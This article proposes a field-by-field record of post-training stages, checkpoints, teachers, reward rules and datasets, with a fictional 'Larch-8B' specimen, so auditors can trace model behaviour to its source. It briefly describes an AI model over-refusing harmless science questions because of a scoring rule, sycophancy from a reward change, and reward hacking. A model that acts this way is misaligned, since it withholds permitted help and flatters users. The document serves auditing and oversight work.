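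An auditor can learn whether a benchmark was in the training data without seeing the data if the developer searches it and reports the result. The developer has to name the benchmark and its version, list the training stages searched, explain what counted as a match, and give the number of matches. Even a result for a few benchmarks, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, helps an auditor interested in one of them. The search should cover post-training too, since test questions can enter through RL tasks or through answers written by a teacher model.

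To trace how a teacher model shaped the trained model, an auditor needs to know the teacher's role as well as its name. A teacher can write responses, supply token probabilities, choose between answers or score attempts, and the auditor would look for its influence in a different place in each case. The auditor also needs the teacher's exact version and, ideally, a label on every example naming the model that wrote it. Goodfire's most effective fix for OLMo 2 depended on such labels.

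Ideally, the record should include the reward model or verifier itself, so that an auditor can run it on new answers to learn what training rewarded. Otherwise, it should give the scoring rules, the reward model's name and the model it was built from. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a study of more than 100 reward models, found that a reward model's abilities depend on which post-trained model it was built from, even within one model family. A description such as "a reward model trained on our preference data" therefore omits an important detail by not naming the base model.

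The record must also state which parts of a dataset the developer used. For example, one of the RL stages in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, used only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. An open reward model supplied all the scores in that stage. An auditor who saw only the dataset's name would probably study the human preferences, which had no direct effect on that stage.

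Finally, an auditor may want to know what changed since the last version. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state in each release which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed and where the evidence is. This takes one line for each part of the training and lets the auditor tell an unchanged procedure from one the developer forgot to mention.

### Existing proposals

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a form for documenting systems that keep changing after deployment. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the people it affects, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance. Designers record how they built the reward, which metrics they used for tuning but left out of the reward, which cases of reward hacking they already knew about, and how they combined and scaled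 several reward terms. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why the combination matters, since it added a new reward signal to an older one and made the model sycophantic.

The most distinctive part of a Reward Report is its changelog, which records each update and the reason for it. One of Gilbert and colleagues' example reports, for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, includes the question of which outputs would make the designers take it offline. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw downloaded copies, but it can still add newly discovered faults to the report. The form has no questions about the order of training stages, the checkpoints between them or the names of teacher models.

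*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers the most detailed proposal for fine-tuning data. It documents 1,858 datasets in 44 collections, recording each dataset's identifiers, languages, tasks, topics, length, format, original sources, creators and licenses. It also marks the collections that contain text from OpenAI's models. The project's software combines the entries for any selection of datasets into one summary, called a Data Provenance Card. The topics come from a sample of 100 examples per dataset, which is enough to describe a dataset but not to find a few hundred flattering answers in it.

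Their audit also shows that records people fill in by hand can be unreliable. More than 70% of the licenses for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licenses they analyzed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen. Training metadata could easily be just as unreliable, which is a good reason to have software record as much of it as possible.

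The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, created a broader standard for datasets of all kinds. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists its eight areas: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. The standards body OASIS (2025) then set up a committee to develop it further. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gives June 12, 2026 as the deadline for comments on a draft of version 1.0. The standard should help companies decide whether they can use a dataset, but it doesn't cover what a model learned from that dataset.

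IBM tested the standard on data for purposes including fine-tuning and alignment. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that the standard shortened the company's internal reviews of new datasets, although it gives no figures and other improvements contributed. IBM helped create the standard, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that documentation can save a developer some work. IBM also recommended asking which privacy tool was used on a dataset instead of whether the data was anonymized, because the second question requires a legal judgment. Similarly, a training record should give a filter's name and cutoff instead of just claiming that the remaining data is "high-quality".

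AI bills of materials can connect these descriptions to particular files. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes one that combines references to datasets, descriptions of how developers transformed them, and cryptographic links, without including the data itself. But general inventories provide little space to describe post-training. For example, the one in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) uses one field, "Customizations", for both fine-tuning and architecture changes.

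The safety card proposed by Chae and colleagues comes closest to a record of post-training. Developers must list the base model, any other models that influenced the new one, how they did so, and what share of the alignment data came from them. A table lists seven possible steps, including SFT, preference training, RL with human or AI feedback, and safety tuning. For AI feedback, the developer must name the model and state how much of its feedback people checked. But the table has room only for a yes or no, a source of feedback and notes on each step. The card has no dedicated fields for checkpoints between stages, scoring rules or training settings. Chae and colleagues kept it brief to avoid inundating readers with disclosures.

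### The record, field by field

The table below combines these proposals. Where none of them has a suitable field, the last column gives the audit question that requires one.

| Field | What to record | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Every stage in order, including merges, with hashes of the input and output checkpoints and links to them | Chae and colleagues for the steps, Spoczynski and colleagues for the linked hashes |
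| Datasets | Identifier, hash, size, sources, filters and their cutoffs | Mahari and colleagues, the Data & Trust Alliance, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* |
| Use of each dataset | Parts used (prompts, responses or labels) and number of passes | None for the parts used (reward question) |
| Test overlap | Benchmarks, stages searched, definition of a match, number found | Islam and Zaman |
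| Teachers | Name, version, role and share of the data, with a label on each example | Chae and colleagues, but none for the labels (teacher question) |
| Human judgments | Full instructions to writers and raters, number of judgments | Wan and colleagues for the instructions |
| Reward | Reward model or verifier, its base model, scoring rules, weights of combined terms, known failures | Gilbert and colleagues, but none for the base model (reward question) |
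| Starting success rate | Share of attempts that were correct before RL, by type of task | None (refusal question) |
| Algorithm and settings | Method, code version, values of all settings | Gilbert and colleagues, Open Source Initiative |
| Safety data | Number, topics and authors of examples, test results before and after | Chae and colleagues |
| Unplanned events | Rollbacks, faulty scoring, accidental access to answers | None (reward question) |
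| Changes | For every field above, whether it is inherited, changed, new or unknown | Islam and Zaman, Gilbert and colleagues |

The record includes a field for unplanned events because of cases like the stray access token in K2-Horizon's sandboxes. Gilbert and colleagues ask about engineering tricks that have a surprisingly large effect, but accidents can affect a model just as much.

### A specimen record

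The sample record below is for Larch-8B 2.0, a fictional model with 8 billion parameters. Its teacher model, Alder-70B, and all the figures are also fictional. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Four characters represent each full hash.

| Field | SFT | Preference training | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | a41f → 7c09 | 7c09 → e2b8 | e2b8 → 51dd (released) |
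| Data | 400,000 examples | 90,000 pairs | 50,000 questions |
| Parts used | Prompts and responses, two passes | Prompts, both answers and labels, one pass | Prompts and reference answers, eight attempts each |
| Filters | Dropped responses over 4,000 tokens | Dropped pairs on which two raters disagreed | Dropped duplicate questions |
| Test overlap (MATH-500, 13-word match) | 14 problems | 0 | 3 other problems |
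| Teachers | Alder-70B 1.2 wrote 320,000 responses, people wrote the rest (all labeled) | Alder-70B 1.2 wrote all the answers | None |
| Instructions | Writers' guide 3 | Raters' guide 4, which prefers the warmer of two correct answers | None |
| Reward | None | None | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong, 0.3 for declining |
| Known failures | None found | Raters favored long answers | Verifier rejects some correct science answers in unusual units |
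| Starting success rate | Not applicable | Not applicable | Mathematics 60%, science 20% (of attempted answers) |
| Algorithm | Standard SFT | DPO, β = 0.1 | GRPO, ε = 0.2 |
| Safety data | 12,000 refusals by Alder-70B | 6,000 pairs that prefer a refusal, mostly on chemistry and biology | None |
| Unplanned events | None | None | One rollback after a crash |
| Since version 1.0 | Inherited, same checkpoint | New pairs and guide | New stage |

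According to the record, Larch's pretraining is the same as in version 1.0, its developer has not published the pretraining text, and nobody has searched that text for benchmark problems. A full record would list every setting and link to the guides, but this one is enough for some useful attributions.

An auditor gives each checkpoint 1,000 harmless science questions. The model declines 4% of them after SFT, 5% after preference training and 18% after RL, so the jump came during RL. On mathematics questions, the refusal rate stays below 4% throughout. Under the recorded scoring rule, training favors declining when fewer than 30% of the model's attempted answers are correct. Accuracy on attempted questions started at 20% in science and 60% in mathematics, so the rule should encourage refusals only in science, which matches the test results.

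The entry on known failures suggests another explanation, because the verifier rejects some correct science answers and the true success rate may therefore be higher than 20%. The auditor can have checkpoint e2b8 answer a sample of the questions and grade the answers by hand. If 35% are correct, the scoring rule would have favored answering, on average, with a working verifier. The developer should then fix the verifier before changing the score for declining. Repeating RL with the corrected verifier would show whether the fix removes the refusals.

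The auditor can only partly answer the other questions. At least 17 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 were in the post-training data, so the auditor can recalculate Larch's score without them, but the pretraining text may contain others. If Larch's refusals in conversation sound oddly formal, the auditor can check whether Alder-70B's do too, since it wrote all the refusals in the SFT data. If version 2.0 flatters users more than version 1.0 did, the increase must have come after SFT, because both versions share an SFT checkpoint. The auditor would first investigate the raters' preference for warmer answers.

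Now suppose the developer leaves out checkpoint e2b8, from the end of preference training. The auditor can see that refusals on science questions rose from 4% after SFT to 18% in the released model, but not during which stage they rose. The auditor can no longer attribute the refusals to RL, because the scoring rule could explain the rise, but so could the 6,000 preference pairs that favor refusing, most of which concern chemistry and biology. The auditor also can't grade the model's answers from just before RL, and anyone who wanted to repeat RL would have to repeat preference training first. The attributions based on the teacher, the test overlap and the SFT checkpoint would be unaffected.

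### Value, cost and access

Nobody appears to have measured how much each field helps an auditor, so the table ranks the fields by a rough judgment of their value relative to their cost, based mainly on which records the successful tracing experiments used. The two right-hand columns list what vetted researchers and regulators would receive beyond the public version.

| Field | Value | Cost | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulators |
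|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and changes | High | Very low | All | Nothing more | Reasons for the main choices |
| Checkpoints | High | Low | All, except any that the developer considers unsafe | The rest | The rest |
| Scoring rules and known failures | High | Low to moderate | Rules and failures in words | Reward model and verifier | The same, with all test results |
| Teachers | High | Low, apart from legal risk | Names, versions and roles | Label on each example | Labels, agreements with the teachers' owners |
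| Instructions to raters | Fairly high | Low | Full text | Sample of disagreements between raters | The same |
| Settings and starting success rates | Medium | Low to moderate | Main values | All values | All values |
| Safety data and unplanned events | High | Moderate | Counts, topics and test results | Searches of the examples | Full incident reports |
| Test overlap | Medium | Moderate | Counts and method | Search tool | Search tool |
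| SFT and preference data | Very high | High | Sources, sizes and filters | Searches, probes and retraining on the developer's machines | Samples that the regulator chooses |
| RL tasks and logs | High for agents | High | Description | Sample of tasks and attempts | Any log on request |
| Pretraining text | High for benchmark questions, otherwise medium | Very high | Sources and shares | Search tool | Samples that the regulator chooses |

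The SFT and preference data may be the most valuable items, but they rank low here because they can be expensive or legally risky to release. A developer that can publish them still should. Checkpoints are much cheaper to release, and the developer has usually saved them already. At two bytes per parameter, each Larch checkpoint takes up 16 gigabytes, and one from a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. The developer may not want to publish a checkpoint from before safety training, although attackers can already remove refusals from the released weights at little cost.

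Software can fill in part of the record. The training platform described in *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces a signed bill of materials for every training job, which anyone can check with the platform's public key. The bill covers only the training step, so people would still have to document the filters, the instructions to raters and the known failures.

For the regulators' version, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) suggests adding Reward Reports to the conformity assessments that government agencies already carry out, with certification as the long-term goal. This version is also a suitable place for the developer's reasons, since regulators can demand evidence for them. The public version should contain a hash of each fuller version. Otherwise, a developer could give researchers one account and a regulator another without either knowing.

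### Records for fine-tuned and merged models

When someone fine-tunes Larch, the new model's record should link to Larch's and add its own stages. It should include at least the hash of the parent's weights, the hash of the parent's record, the new data and its authors, the method and settings, and the hash of the result. Chae and colleagues similarly let developers refer to the base model's safety card but not copy it word for word. A copy can easily become outdated, and readers can't tell which parts someone has rechecked.

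A descendant model's record can inherit its parent's training history through a link, but it should mark every inherited test result as "not retested" until someone repeats the test. Larch was trained on 12,000 refusals by Alder-70B, and that remains part of the history of every model built from Larch. However, Larch's 18% refusal rate on science questions may change after even a small fine-tune. Chae and colleagues require new safety tests after any significant modification and suggest at least a spot check after any fine-tuning. If the parent has no record, the descendant's developer should write "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank, since a blank could also mean that nothing happened.

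A merged model's record should list the hash of each parent model, the merging formula and its settings. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a general standard for describing where data came from, suits models with several parents because it represents files, the activities that produced them and the people involved as separate items. Suppose someone averages Larch's weights with those of an undocumented role-play model, and the merged model insults users. If the role-play model also insults users but Larch doesn't, the role-play model is the likely source, though the auditor can't trace the insults any further back. If neither parent insults users, the merge may be responsible.

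Distillation needs a separate kind of link in the training record, because a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. If a developer trains another model on Larch's answers, that model's record should list Larch as a teacher, along with the number of answers and the version of Larch that generated them. An auditor who finds a fault in Larch could then search for its students as well as its fine-tuned descendants.

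Developers also learn about faults after release. If Larch's developer found another problem with the verifier, it should add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place, so that existing links and hashes still work. Hugging Face could then follow the links and show the correction on every descendant's page. Chae and colleagues call for tools of this kind, including signed model cards and platform features that pass information about a model's ancestry through each round of fine-tuning and redistribution.
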